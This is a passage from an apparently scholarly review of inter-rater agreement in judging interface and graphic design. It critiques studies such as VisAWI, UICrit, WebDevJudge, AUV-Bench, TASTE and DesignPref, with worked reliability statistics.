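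That is encouraging for rubrics, but with 39 people per version, the margin of error on each difference is about 0.44 standard deviations, so the study could have missed a halo effect half the size of the color effect.

In another experiment, a designer who knew nothing about the questionnaire made an attractive and an unattractive version of a health website, which differed in color, density, picture quality and typography. The 375 participants' ratings of the two versions differed on all four facets, most on craftsmanship (1.60 standard deviations) and least on diversity (0.49). This shows that the facets are sensitive to design quality in general, but because all the features changed together, the experiment can't show which ones affected which facet.

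### How far the participants agreed

Moshagen and Thielsch report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.94 for the total score. Cronbach's alpha measures internal consistency, meaning how well one person's answers to different statements go together. Unlike Krippendorff's alpha, it does not measure whether different people agree about a website.

Their published figures allow an estimate of that agreement. Each person rated one randomly chosen site, so each of the 42 sites had about 12 raters. For the total score, the ratio of the mean square between sites to the mean square within sites, known as *F*, was 2.72. Dividing the top and bottom of the single-rating ICC formula by the mean square within sites gives

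ICC = (*F* − 1) / (*F* + *k* − 1) = 1.72 / 13.9 = 0.12

where *k* is the number of raters per site. The same calculation gives 0.15 for simplicity, 0.15 for diversity, 0.11 for craftsmanship and 0.08 for colorfulness. Averaging 12 raters brings the reliability of the total to 0.63, and reaching 0.80 would take about 29. One person can therefore answer all 18 statements very consistently and still say little about what the next person will think of the page.

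About 88% of the variance in total scores therefore lies between people who rated the same site. It reflects taste, strictness and error. The correlations between facets must come largely from these differences between raters, so they mostly describe how one person's reactions to the facets are related. They mix *t*, the correlation between true qualities, with *e*, the correlation between one rater's deviations. Separating the two would require different raters for each facet, as in the essay study by Lai and colleagues.

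The low agreement also weakens one of Moshagen and Thielsch's arguments for validity. They point out that the best- and worst-rated sites differ by about two standard deviations, with averages of 4.90 and 2.72 on the seven-point scale. But with 12 raters per site, the highest and lowest of 42 averages would differ by about 1.4 points even if all the sites were equally good.

The way researchers choose statements also makes the parts look more separate than they are. After the first round, Moshagen and Thielsch kept only statements that loaded clearly on one factor and not substantially on any other. In the next round, they dropped nine more for loading on several factors. This is normal practice and produces clean scales, but it also removes any statement about a feature that affects several facets at once, as many features of a web page do.

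### The questionnaires compared with the six criteria

| Criterion | Classical and expressive scales | VisAWI |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | "Symmetric", "clean" | Most simplicity statements |
| Typography | Nothing | Nothing |
| Color | Nothing | Four colorfulness statements |
| Hierarchy | Partly "clear" | Partly "easy to grasp" |
| Responsiveness | Nothing | Nothing |
| Functionality | Nothing | Nothing |

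Functionality is deliberately absent because both questionnaires measure looks. The lack of typography is more surprising. Only five of the 84 statements in the original VisAWI pool were about text, fonts or links, and none of the final 18 mentions them. This doesn't show that typography is unimportant or that people can't judge it separately. Bad typography may lower the craftsmanship score, but a designer couldn't tell from that score that the typeface was the cause.

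None of the six criteria (layout, typography, color, hierarchy, responsiveness and functionality) rewards originality, so a neat copy of a stock template could get full marks. The eight criteria in AUV-Bench also leave originality out. Lavie and Tractinsky, however, devote half of their questionnaire to creativity. VisAWI's closest equivalent is diversity, which correlates with appeal almost as strongly as simplicity does. Rubric writers may avoid originality because it is hard to describe what each scoring level looks like, and Moshagen and Thielsch say that some of VisAWI's diversity statements may be too general to guide a designer.

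Researchers still use both overall and separate ratings. The four statements in *Grounding GUI Design in Computational Psychology* closely match four VisAWI statements, one from each facet. In *A Deep Learning Model for the Assessment of the Visual Aesthetics*, Lima, Gresse von Wangenheim and colleagues (2024) trained a model on screenshots of Android apps that volunteers had rated for overall beauty. They note that there is still no consensus on how to assess the visual aesthetics of interfaces.

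### Whether beauty raises usability ratings

Early studies of cash machines suggested that raters can't separate an interface's functionality from its looks, although rubrics that score the two separately assume they can. *Aesthetics and apparent usability* (Tractinsky, 1997) describes a Japanese study by Kurosu and Kashimura in which people judged screen layouts without using them. Ratings of beauty and apparent ease of use correlated at 0.59, and Tractinsky's own experiments in Israel also found very high correlations.

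Tractinsky, Katz and Ikar (2000), in *What is beautiful is usable*, tested whether the link between beauty and perceived usability persists after people use a system. They had 132 engineering students rate nine layouts of a simulated cash machine from 1 to 10. The layouts had identical elements in different arrangements. Each student then did 11 tasks on a layout they had rated high, medium or low for beauty. For about half of the students, the researchers made the machine harder to use by adding delays that averaged nine seconds per task and buttons that didn't respond to the first press. Tasks took an average of 37.5 seconds on this version and 23.5 seconds on the normal one.

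Beauty and usability ratings correlated at 0.66 before use and 0.71 afterward. Students who used a layout they found beautiful rated it as more usable, although beauty had no effect on how long the tasks took. The delays and faulty buttons had no significant effect on the usability ratings. Tractinsky and colleagues also asked about the amount of information on the screen, and those ratings correlated only weakly with beauty (−0.26) and ease of use (−0.18). They take this as evidence that students could distinguish between attributes, but the evidence is weak. More information is neither good nor bad in itself, so a general liking for a screen would not raise or lower that rating.

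Studies of other products found similar results. Sauer and Sonderegger (2011) report that people who operated simulated mobile phones also rated the attractive ones as more usable. Monk and Lelos painted can openers to make them more or less attractive, and people generally rated the more beautiful ones as more usable. Monk and Lelos also considered whether rating a product's looks affects a person's other ratings. If so, including looks in a rubric with other criteria might create some of the correlation between those ratings.

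Later experiments contradict the original finding. In *Is beautiful really usable* (2012), Tuch, Roth and colleagues built four versions of an online shop by combining high or low beauty with high or low usability. Eighty participants rated the shop before and after searching it for products. Beauty did not affect perceived usability, but usability affected how beautiful the shop seemed after use. In *Exploring the Boundary Conditions of the Effect of Aesthetics on Perceived Usability*, participants repeated their tasks on four occasions. Their ratings on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire, depended on the occasion and the product's actual usability, not on its looks.

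These experiments used different products and questionnaires, so it isn't clear why their results conflict. The evidence that looks influence usability ratings is strongest for people who have only seen a picture. This fits VisAWI's own data, where the total score correlated with perceived usability at 0.64 when people only looked at the websites, but at 0.31 when they first had to search a site for information. Part of that drop may be because the people who searched all saw the same site in one of two color schemes, which left less variation in the scores.

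Raters who see only a screenshot are therefore likely to score functionality by looks. The results of Tuch and colleagues suggest that difficulty of use can also affect ratings of looks, so a designer who has just struggled with the repair shop's booking form may judge its typography more harshly. The safest arrangement is to have some raters score looks from screenshots and others score functionality after completing set tasks.

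### UICrit

The participants in most of these studies were students or ordinary web users, but *UICrit* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) collected ratings and 3,059 written critiques of 983 Android app screens from seven designers. All seven had worked professionally, though six had two years of experience or less. Before filling in the rubric for each screen, a designer wrote down the screen's main task, criticized the design with reference to published guidelines, and picked out valid comments from a list generated by a language model.

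Using the rubric, the designer scores aesthetics and usability out of 10, two aspects of usability (learnability and efficiency) out of 5, and finally overall quality out of 10. Average scores for aesthetics, usability and overall quality were all close to 6.

Aesthetics and usability correlated at 0.875. Duan and colleagues suggest that ugly screens are harder to use, and that teams who work hard on one quality also work hard on the other. Both explanations are plausible, but they can't easily explain such a high correlation. If *r* is the reliability of one designer's rating, the correlation between that designer's two scores is *rt* + (1 − *r*)*e*, where *t* is the correlation between true aesthetics and true usability, and *e* is the correlation between the errors in the two scores. Even if *t* is 1 and *r* is 0.6, which would be good for a single rating of design, *e* must be (0.875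 − 0.6) / 0.4, or about 0.69. If *r* is 0.35, *e* must be about 0.81. Unless individual designers are far more reliable than that, halo or general strictness must account for much of the correlation. The designers also judged usability from a static screen, where looks are most likely to influence their ratings.

Duan and colleagues had only one designer rate each screen so that they could cover more screens. This makes it impossible to calculate agreement between designers, because every coefficient of inter-rater reliability needs at least two ratings of some of the same designs. For the same reason, the dataset can't show how much of the 0.875 is due to halo.

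Duan and colleagues told the designers to base the overall score on their scores for the separate dimensions, so a high correlation between the overall score and the dimension scores would mainly show that the designers followed instructions. To test whether aesthetics and usability cover what designers mean by good design, researchers would need overall scores from designers who had not seen the rubric.

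The critiques are more informative about the parts of design quality than the scores are. Duan and colleagues grouped them by similarity of meaning and found five topics: layout, color contrast, text readability, button usability and learnability. Text readability is close to the typography criterion that both questionnaires lack. Hierarchy has no topic of its own, and in the first round of labeling, problems with it appeared under layout, text, buttons and learnability. The topics partly reflect the guidelines the designers had in front of them, and a common complaint is not necessarily a separate dimension of quality. Still, a designer who gives the repair-shop page a low score for hierarchy may be describing the same faults that lower its layout and typography scores.

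## Experiments that compare rating with and without criteria

UICrit has only one designer per screen, so it can't show whether criteria make designers agree. For web pages, the most direct evidence comes from a small annotation study that Li and colleagues ran while building WebDevJudge. Without criteria, the two annotators agreed on 65.0% of 100 pairs, with ties counted. In a round of 50 pairs with a rubric, agreement was 92.0%.

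Most of the 27-point gain comes from the tie label, and there is no evidence that the new labels are closer to what users want.

### The rubric tree

Li and colleagues used a separate checklist tree for each request, since a chess game and a book review page need different features. Each tree has three branches (intention, static quality and dynamic behavior), which divide into smaller parts until a rater can mark each one as implemented or not.

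For the repair-shop page, an intention leaf might be that customers can arrange a repair. Under static quality, the price list would split into one leaf for service names and another for prices. The dynamic branch would cover single actions, such as typing a phone number, and longer sequences, such as submitting the form and getting a confirmation.

Writing one tree by hand took about 20 minutes, not counting research, so Li and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, write trees for the full dataset. These averaged about 30 leaves, with 3.6 for intention, 15.6 for static quality and 10.6 for dynamic behavior. To check them, a third annotator applied model-written trees to the same 50 pairs.

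| Condition | Pairs | Agreement, ties counted | Agreement, ties left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 100 | 65.0% | 91.3% |
| Human-written trees | 50 | 92.0% | 95.5% |
| Model-written trees | 50 | 90.0% | 95.1% |

Agreement was 89.7% on a sample from the final round of annotation, which used model-written trees. The gain also remains after correcting for chance. Kappa, calculated using the label proportions of the finished benchmark and counting ties, rises from about 0.44 without a rubric to about 0.87 with human-written trees.

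### Most of the gain is in the ties

The published percentages come from so few pairs that only a handful of counts can produce them. For human-written trees, for example, 95.5% fits 42 matching verdicts on 44 pairs where both annotators named a winner. If both annotators called four of the other six pairs ties, and only one annotator called each of the last two a tie, they agreed on 46 of 50 pairs, which matches the published 92.0%. Trying every possible count gives the ranges below, assuming that "ties left out" means dropping any pair that either annotator called a tie.

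| Disagreements per 100 pairs | No rubric | Human-written trees |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators named opposite winners | 2 to 6 | 2 to 4 |
| One called a tie, the other named a winner | 29 to 33 | 4 to 6 |
| Total | 35 | 8 |

Disagreements about whether a pair was a tie fell by at least 23 per 100 pairs. Opposite verdicts were rare from the start, and their frequency may not have changed.

A tree reduces disagreement about ties almost automatically, because two pages rarely pass exactly the same number of 30 items. But Li and colleagues also wrote guidelines to go with the trees. Annotators were supposed to state a preference, not a tie, whenever they could see an important difference, and to put working functions ahead of looks unless the request was mainly about design. Either guideline could raise agreement without a tree. If the annotators already had them in the 50-pair round, the one sentence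 about ties may have produced much of the increase in agreement credited to the rubric. A round with the guidelines but no trees would have settled this.

The gain is still useful for a benchmark that tests judges on all three labels. A sixth of WebDevJudge's pairs are ties, and a judge can't do well on them if the human annotators applied the tie label inconsistently. The rubric changed little for someone who only wants to know which page is better.

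### Limits of the WebDevJudge comparison

The 27-point gain has a margin of error of about 12 points, so chance differences between the two sets of pairs probably don't explain it. Without ties, the gain is about four points, which is well within the margin of error.

A bigger problem is that the annotators were two of the paper's authors, both with backgrounds in computer science and software engineering, so they knew what the rubric was for and probably read its items in similar ways. Professional designers who had no part in writing the rubric might agree less. If the same two people worked on both rounds, they had also already practiced on 100 pairs before they first used a tree.

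The choice of pages also favored the rubric. Li and colleagues had a model score each request from 0 to 10 for how much interaction it called for, then dropped those below 8. The scoring instructions give a request for a "unique and incredibly beautiful design" as an example of a 3 and a site selling craft chocolate bars as an example of a 5. A landing page for a bicycle repair shop would probably have been dropped too. The study therefore tested the rubric on games, tools and apps, where many important questions have yes-or-no answers.

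Even the static branch is mostly a list of parts. The model that wrote the trees was instructed to include every visible element, break it into its smallest pieces, and write leaves that a rater can verify as implemented or not. A user profile, for example, becomes a picture, a name and a short biography. A page could pass all three items with the name in pale gray on white, because the items don't measure appearance. Annotators could still consider appearance, since their guidelines were to use it to decide between two pages that both worked well.

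The study also doesn't show whether the rubric brought the annotators' labels closer to users' judgments or only increased agreement among the annotators. Each pair came from a public collection in which the person who typed the request had also voted on the two pages. Without the rubric, the annotators matched these votes on 53.0% of pairs with ties counted and 77.4% with ties left out. Li and colleagues report no such figure for labels made with the rubric.

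The users' votes may be unreliable, because each came from one person whom nobody checked. Users could also vote for a tie in which both pages were bad, which could hide a real difference between them. But the users knew what they had wanted. The two engineers agreed with each other more often than with the users, so they shared a view of quality that many users did not.

### Rewriting a rubric in a design course

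Kulkarni, Koh and colleagues (2013) ran a test with many more participants, reported in *Peer and Self Assessment in Massive Online Classes*. In their free online course in interaction design, students graded each other's work. The course ran twice in 2012, and a total of 5,876 students submitted at least one of the five assignments, each a step toward designing a website. All graders used rubrics, so the test compares one rubric with a better one.

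Students first practiced on work that staff had already graded, until their grades came close to the staff's or they had done five examples. Each then graded five classmates' submissions, one of which also had a staff grade that the student couldn't see. This produced 99 staff-graded submissions, with a median of 160 student grades per submission. In the course, a student's peer grade was the median of four or five classmates' grades. To test the accuracy of these peer grades, Kulkarni and colleagues repeatedly drew five student grades at random and compared their median with the staff grade.

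After the first run, they rewrote the rubric items on which students and staff disagreed most. One extra-credit item concerned photographs of user-testing sessions. The original version gave 3 points for fewer than three photographs, or for photographs that didn't show an interesting moment. It gave 5 points for at least three photographs that all showed interesting moments and had meaningful captions. Five photographs, four of them interesting, fitted neither description. The new version gave 0 points for no photographs of interesting moments, 1 point for one, 3 for two, and 5 for three or more.

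| Measure | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Grading error | 12.4% | 9.9% |
| Peer grade within 5% of the staff grade | 34.0% | 42.9% |
| Peer grade within 10% of the staff grade | 56.9% | 65.5% |

Items worked better when they had unambiguous wording, clearly specified dimensions and the same sentence structure at every level. This is useful advice for design rubrics, but Kulkarni and colleagues did not randomly assign students to the old and new versions. The second run had different students and different staff graders, because some of the best students from the first run joined as teaching assistants. Since these assistants had learned to grade as students, they may well have graded more like students.

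The new photograph item is easier to apply partly because it depends on a count, and it no longer mentions captions. Some of the gain in agreement may therefore have come from changes that made the item less valid.

Even staff who shared a rubric often disagreed. In a third run of the course, three staff members independently graded each of 50 submissions. All three grades were within 5% of the submission's overall grade for only 28% of submissions, and within 10% for 42%. The staff usually differed because they interpreted the task differently. On an assignment to draw storyboards of users' needs, for example, they disagreed about how far a storyboard should commit the student to one design. Clearer wording could settle that, but only once the staff agreed on what a good storyboard is.

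Adding student graders helped less than the Spearman–Brown formula might suggest. One student's grade was within 10% of the staff grade 41.4% of the time. The median of five student grades was that close 60.4% of the time, and the median of eleven was that close 64.1% of the time. Even 101 graders would have improved on the result for five by only 8.1 percentage points. A larger panel gives a better estimate of what students think, but students as a group seem to differ from staff.

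Some of that difference was cultural. Students graded work from their own country 3.6% higher on average, although they didn't know who had made it. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that students may understand local designs better, favor them, value different qualities, or read the rubric differently. An international panel that rates interfaces could have the same problem, and better descriptions of score levels would address only differences in how raters read the rubric.

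Strictness was easier to reduce. In an experiment with 756 students, some were told whether the last grade they gave was too high, too low or about right compared with the staff's. Their later grades had an average error of 6.77%, against 7.74% for students who were not told. This effect is smaller than the one in the before-and-after comparison of rubrics, but it is better established because the control group came from the same run of the course.

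### Principles for novice critics

*Almost an Expert* (Yuan, Luther and colleagues, 2016) tested whether design principles help beginners write useful critiques. Fifteen students in a design course each submitted a weather dashboard, and 36 people hired online reviewed the designs. Twelve counted as experts because they had a design degree and professional experience. The researchers randomly assigned reviewers to work with or without a list of principles from the course instructors. Reviewers with the list chose a principle, marked the relevant part of the design and added comments. The students then rated each critique from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, without knowing who had written it or how.

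Students found the experts' critiques more helpful than the novices' when reviewers did not have the list of criteria, but there was no statistically significant difference when they did. The list also led reviewers to write more specific and more positive comments, which students rated highly. This supports the idea that criteria direct attention.

Yuan and colleagues measured how helpful critiques seemed. Two reviewers can write equally helpful critiques that contradict each other, so the study does not show that criteria improve agreement. The principles had short descriptions but no score levels, which made them closer to a list of topics than to a rubric. They also closely matched the rubric for grading the assignment, so students may have valued comments for using the terms their instructors would use.

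The comparison of experts with novices is weaker than the comparison of reviewers with and without the list. Eleven of the twelve experts came from oDesk, a site for skilled freelancers, where they earned $30 for eight designs. All but one of the other workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, where they earned $3 for four, or one-fifth as much per design. The higher pay may partly explain why the experts wrote better unaided critiques. In an informal comparison, highly rated critiques by unaided experts also gave clear reasons for their suggestions more often than novices' critiques, whose reasons tended to be shallow even when the novices had the list.

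### When the layout of a rubric creates a halo

Most rubrics are grids, with one row per criterion and the same number of levels in every row. Western Australia's state writing test for schools used a rubric mostly of this kind, with nine criteria. The total scores of about 87,000 students clustered around 9, 18 and 27 because raters gave many students nearly the same level on every criterion. A student with nine 2s, for example, scored 18. About 55% of students got the same level on at least seven of the nine criteria.

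The researchers tested whether a halo effect explained the pattern, since raters had to make an overall judgment before scoring the criteria. They had nine raters score each piece of writing, each on one criterion and without knowing the others' scores, but the pattern remained. They then removed overlaps between the descriptions of the criteria, which helped only modestly. For example, a story with a beginning and a complication almost automatically had "two or more related ideas".

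Finally, the test's developers compared about 100 pieces of student writing and gave each criterion as many levels as they could tell apart. Sentence structure and vocabulary got seven levels each, and paragraphing got three. When schools used the new rubric with about 72,000 students, the bunching disappeared, and it did not return in later years.

The new rubric spread out the total scores, but this doesn't prove that the criteria became independent. Totals would also spread out if a rater turned one general impression into a score out of seven, another out of five and another out of three. The index of internal reliability fell only from 0.96 to 0.94, so scores on the criteria still rose and fell together. Better evidence for the new rubric comes from a separate test in which 20 judges each made about 100 pairwise comparisons of student writing. The scale built from these comparisons correlated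 at 0.92 with scores from the new rubric, though there was no equivalent figure for the old one.

When rating interfaces, it is better to choose the number of levels for each criterion by looking at real pages. Raters may distinguish six levels of layout but only three of responsiveness, such as broken on a phone, usable with faults, and fully adapted. With a uniform five-level grid, like the one in AUV-Bench, they would have to invent two more levels of responsiveness. The Australian results also suggest that giving each criterion to a different rater, as Lai and colleagues did, can't help much if two criteria describe the same thing or the levels don't match visible differences.

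### Whether the overall score should come first

Some projects collect both an overall score and scores on separate criteria from the same rater. Writing assessors usually ask for the overall score first so that the criteria don't influence it. Singer and LeMahieu (2011) tested whether the order matters in *The Effect of Scoring Order*, using 257 student papers from grades 6 to 8. Trained teachers scored every paper on a six-point scale under each condition in the table, with two raters per paper each time.

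| Condition | Mean overall score | Mean of the six criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Overall and separate scores from different teachers | 2.79 | 2.81 |
| Overall score first, then criteria | 2.77 | 2.86 |
| Criteria first, then overall score | 3.00 | 3.11 |

Overall scores were higher when teachers gave them after scoring the criteria, but almost unchanged when teachers gave them first. Singer and LeMahieu conclude that the overall score should come first. They suggest that teachers who score criteria look repeatedly for evidence that a paper deserves a given level, and that this raises their scores.

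Singer and LeMahieu's own figures count against that explanation. Teachers who scored only the criteria searched for evidence just as often as those who scored the criteria first, yet their scores averaged 2.81, compared with 3.11. Neither group gave an overall score before scoring the criteria, so order can't easily account for the difference. The six teachers in the criteria-first condition may have been more lenient, which random assignment doesn't rule out in so small a group.

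The study also can't show which order makes raters agree more. Agreement on the overall score was 94% to 96% in every condition, but scores one point apart counted as agreement. If raters gave a quarter of the papers a 2, half a 3 and a quarter a 4, two raters would agree 87.5% of the time by chance.

The teachers' accounts are more informative about how one score affects another. When they scored the criteria first, they reached the overall score very quickly, and one said that adding it was "like icing on the cake". A teacher who gave the overall score first described feeling pressure to make the criterion scores match it, saying, "I had to remind myself that the scores did not have to match."

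Asking for the overall score first is an easy and sensible precaution, but it only keeps that score from being influenced by the criterion ratings. A designer who has just given the repair-shop page a 7 overall may feel that a 2 for hierarchy looks inconsistent. Researchers who want to know whether the composite tracks overall judgment should collect the two scores from different people.

### Experienced raters and pairwise comparisons

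The same problem affects *Assessor experience, not rubric type, determines grading reliability in biosciences coursework* (Chamberlain, Francis and Herrick, 2026). Over four years, two independent assessors graded each of 274 undergraduate essays, using guidance written for holistic grading on 212 essays and for analytic grading on the other 62. Each assessor gave every essay they graded both an overall score and separate scores. The scores from the two methods for the same essay did not differ significantly under either set of guidance.

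This is weak evidence that the methods are interchangeable, because an assessor who has already scored an essay one way is likely to give it a similar score the other way. Chamberlain and colleagues also found that experienced assessors agreed more closely with the final grade than less experienced ones. This is plausible and fits the online design course, where staff agreed with each other more than students did. But experience wasn't randomly assigned, so the word "determines" in the paper's title is too strong. The result could also be partly circular if experienced assessors had more influence over the final grade.

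Changing the rubric and changing the raters can have the same effect on the data. If one benchmark has professional designers rate with a rubric, and another has students give overall scores, higher agreement in the first is only weak evidence that the rubric improved agreement.

Pairwise comparison may also improve agreement without any criteria. In a master's thesis, *How Reliable is Performance-Based Assessment?*, Sievers (2023) had 135 psychology students judge 30 short essays by one of three methods. Overall scores and criterion scores had low to moderate inter-rater reliability, while pairwise comparisons had high reliability. Sievers had expected criterion scores to be the most reliable.

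Sievers had to use different reliability coefficients for the methods, so these results don't show that comparison is better. The thesis reports intraclass correlations for the first two methods and a coefficient for the whole scale for comparisons. The whole-scale coefficient rises as judges make more comparisons, much as averaging more raters raises the reliability of a score. Sievers acknowledges this problem and also partly attributes the results to a rubric with too many criteria. The thesis cites an earlier experiment in which criterion scores were more reliable than comparisons, possibly because the rubric produced more data for each piece of work.

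Sievers also cites a meta-analysis in which reliability of about 0.7 took an average of 13 comparisons per item, and 0.9 took 26 to 37. Each comparison covers two pages, so twenty landing pages would need roughly 130 comparisons to reach 0.7 and 260 to 370 to reach 0.9.

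## How far professional designers agree, criterion by criterion

Students, teachers and software engineers did most of the rating in the experiments with and without criteria. Professional designers might agree more, because they share training and vocabulary, or less, because they hold stronger opinions. Agreement among designers is low in two datasets from 2026, where several designers judged the same work on named criteria, and in two others, where designers made overall choices between interfaces. Two designers comparing the same two designs prefer the same one roughly 55% to 65% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

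### Eight criteria on web pages

For AUV-Bench, Deng and colleagues recruited 51 designers with at least three years in industry. For each of 1,395 web pages, three of them independently rated a screenshot. All the designers first studied 40 example pages, one for each score level on each of the eight criteria. The levels also had written descriptions. For color, a 4 means a harmonious palette with a few minor issues, and a 3 means several noticeable problems, such as too little contrast between text and background.

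| Criterion | Krippendorff's alpha | ICC, average of three designers |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | 0.431 | 0.694 |
| Image–text fit | 0.402 | 0.667 |
| Component consistency | 0.399 | 0.672 |
| Visual style consistency | 0.366 | 0.635 |
| Imagery | 0.346 | 0.614 |
| Typography | 0.334 | 0.609 |
| Copy quality | 0.334 | 0.610 |
| Color | 0.328 | 0.596 |
| Mean of the eight | 0.368 | 0.637 |

Every alpha is far below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. With nearly 1,400 pages, each alpha has a standard error of about 0.02, so chance probably doesn't explain the gap between layout and color. The bottom four criteria are too close together to rank.

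The designers agreed least on color, even though the guidelines behind the rubric set a minimum contrast ratio of 4.5 to 1 for normal text and a 6:3:1 split between primary, secondary and accent colors. The designers judged color by eye, and they also had to decide whether the palette was harmonious. Faults of alignment and spacing may be easier to spot. Copy quality may be hard to judge for a different reason, because the pages contain text in 29 languages and few designers can assess the wording of a button in all of them.

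Some of the disagreement may be carelessness. Deng and colleagues removed seven of the 51 designers because each had given the same extreme score, 1 or 5, to everything. If one professional in seven did that, some of the remaining 44 probably paid little attention too, and the rule would not have caught a designer who gave every page a 3. Differences in strictness also lower the agreement figures, because the three designers rating each page changed from page to page, and a page with two harsh raters got lower scores. The published coefficients don't separate these causes from differences in taste, or show whether the example pages helped, since every designer saw them.

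The benchmark uses the average of the designers' scores as its ground truth. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a reliability of 0.637 for three designers implies 0.369 for one. The number of designers needed for a reliability of 0.80 is then

*n* = 0.80 × (1 − 0.369) / (0.369 × (1 − 0.80)) = 6.8

or seven in practice. Layout would need six and color nine. The present labels also limit how well any automated judge can appear to do. A judge that knew exactly what designers in general think of each page would still have a correlation of only about 0.80 with the average of three designers (the square root of 0.637).

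AUV-Bench has no overall rating, so it can't show whether designers agree more on eight separate criteria than on one overall judgment. Deng and colleagues also don't report the reliability of the eight scores added together. That reliability depends heavily on the halo effect, in which a designer's general impression of a page influences the score on each criterion. The effect is likely here because each designer scored all eight criteria for a page. If pages' true scores on different criteria correlate at 0.7, one designer's total would have a reliability of 0.78 with no halo effect, but 0.48 if that designer's deviations from the true scores correlate at 0.4 across criteria.

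### Nine criteria on graphic designs

*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) collected both overall preferences and judgments on named criteria. It covered graphic design, such as posters, flyers, logos and social media posts, so the results may not carry over to interfaces. Ten designers with 4 to 10 years of experience worked in two panels of five, one with briefs that described the intended style and the other with briefs that described the layout and content. For each brief, they compared images from four AI image generators in pairs, which produced a ranking of the four.

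Zhu and colleagues calculated Kendall's tau for every pair of designers in a panel and averaged it over 80 briefs. These rankings have no ties, so the share of image pairs that two designers put in the same order is (1 + τ)/2.

| Panel | Judgment | Mean tau | Image pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Overall preference | 0.159 | 58% |
| Style | Mood and tone | 0.147 | 57% |
| Style | Visual hierarchy | 0.128 | 56% |
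| Style | Typography (craft) | 0.119 | 56% |
| Style | Color harmony | 0.103 | 55% |
| Content | Overall preference | 0.163 | 58% |
| Content | Typography (accuracy of the requested text) | 0.224 | 61% |
| Content | Spatial accuracy | 0.182 | 59% |
| Content | Color accuracy | 0.144 | 57% |

Designers agreed less on five of the seven named criteria than on overall preference. The two exceptions were whether the image contained the requested text, correctly spelled, and whether its parts were where the brief specified. Designers could check both against the brief.

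Most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. If the briefs are treated as independent, each average has a margin of error of at least 0.034, and the difference between two averages has a margin of at least 0.048. Designers clearly agree more on the accuracy of the requested text than on overall preference, and they probably agree less on color harmony. Their agreement on the other five criteria could be the same as on overall preference.

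On the two typography criteria, designers agreed more about whether the text was correct (tau = 0.224) than about how well it was set (tau = 0.119). The two figures come from different panels, but the gap is large. Asking about spelling would therefore raise agreement on typography but make the ratings a less valid measure of it.

Designers can also disagree when they have a brief to check against. When they gave overall preferences, they also marked each image's departure from the brief as "no", "minor" or "major". A minor departure was a changed but related element, and a major one had nothing to do with the brief. Alpha for these marks was 0.141 in one panel and 0.165 in the other, compared with about 0.19 for the same designers' rankings. On more than half of the images, the panel split only between "no" and "minor". Individual designers marked between 3% and 26% of images "major". They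 evidently set their own thresholds, which could also happen with a checklist for web pages.

Designers might agree less on a single criterion than on an overall preference because two posters can be equally good in color but very different in layout. A designer choosing the better poster overall can use the difference in layout, but one choosing the better use of color may have to guess. Low agreement on color harmony may therefore mean that the four generators were about equally good at it.

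The results show that naming a criterion isn't enough to make designers agree about it. However, TASTE doesn't test rubrics, because it has no described score levels and each type of judgment used its own set of 80 briefs. Some of the gaps in the table may therefore come from the briefs, and nobody can add up one designer's judgments of the same image to see whether the total is more reliable than an overall preference.

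Three of the six authors work at Lica World, whose dataset supplied the briefs, and three work at Contra, the professional network that supplied the designers. Both companies may have a commercial interest in showing that designers' judgments on separate criteria are worth collecting. But the agreement figures don't make the dataset look good, so they are easier to believe.

Zhu and colleagues compared agreement among their designers with agreement among people who had ranked other things, using the same number of raters and items. Mean tau was 0.144 for sushi, 0.216 for films and 0.302 for a collection of AI-generated images, most of them photo-like. They conclude that designers agree about graphic design roughly as much as ordinary users agree about films. Agreement among the designers appears to be lower than that, since seven of their nine averages are closer to the sushi figure than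 to the film figure.

### Overall choices between interfaces

DesignPref is the main source on overall preferences for interfaces. All 20 designers judged the same 600 pairs of mobile screens, with each pair showing two versions of the same screen. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had generated the screens from 100 written descriptions. The designers' agreement on two-way choices had an alpha of 0.248.

Agreement depended on the type of screen. Two designers agreed on 72% of pairs of forms and on 66% to 68% of pairs of lists, phone dialers and search screens. They agreed on only 54% to 57% of pairs of login, camera, media player and legal terms screens. Peng and colleagues had suggested beforehand that login screens leave less room for variation than social media feeds. Agreement on login screens may have been low because two that look nearly the same give a designer little reason to prefer either.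 In line with this, designers said "much better" more often for the types of screen on which they agreed more (a correlation of 0.77 across 20 types). Each type has only about 30 pairs, so the exact order of the types isn't reliable.

Peng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, report the same agreement figures to three decimal places, from the same 20 raters, 600 pairs, 12,000 choices and 1,378 written explanations. The second paper therefore isn't independent confirmation of the first, and a review should count them as one dataset. The first paper calls the raters professional designers, although the entry requirement was one year of professional experience, but the current version of the second describes a group of varied experience that includes students.

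The other set of overall choices concerns usability. Gao, Reinecke and colleagues (2026), in *Training Computer Use Agents to Assess the Usability of Graphical User Interfaces*, had an AI coding agent build working imitations of well-known websites, several per site. They recruited 17 people who had taken university design courses or worked in design, so not all were professionals. Each person judged 30 pairs, choosing the more usable of two imitations of the same site. Alpha was 0.308 on the pairs that more than one person judged.

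The raters could use both sites, but on average they spent 55 seconds on a pair and clicked fewer than five times. That might be long enough to open the repair shop's booking form but not to discover that it loses the customer's phone number. Two raters who tried different parts of a site could disagree because only one had found the fault. Gao and colleagues had expected a fair amount of disagreement anyway, because the same model had built both sites from the same prompt.

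### Why the alphas can't be ranked across studies

Alpha was highest for layout (0.431), followed by usability (0.308) and overall preference (0.248). This order doesn't establish that designers agree best on layout and worst on overall preference, because differences in the designs, the scale and the task can each change alpha without any change in how well the raters judge.

The spread of quality among the designs probably matters most. In AUV-Bench, one designer's ratings had an average reliability of 0.369, which by the ICC formula means that the variance between pages was 0.585 times the unwanted variance. If the standard deviation of page quality were twice as large and the same designers disagreed just as much about each page, the variance between pages would be four times as large and the reliability would rise to 0.70. If the standard deviation were half as large, the reliability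 would fall to 0.13.

The pages in AUV-Bench come from 386 web domains and 11 industries, and some others were generated by AI models. In DesignPref, each screen is compared only with other versions of the same screen. This difference must explain part of the gap between their alphas.

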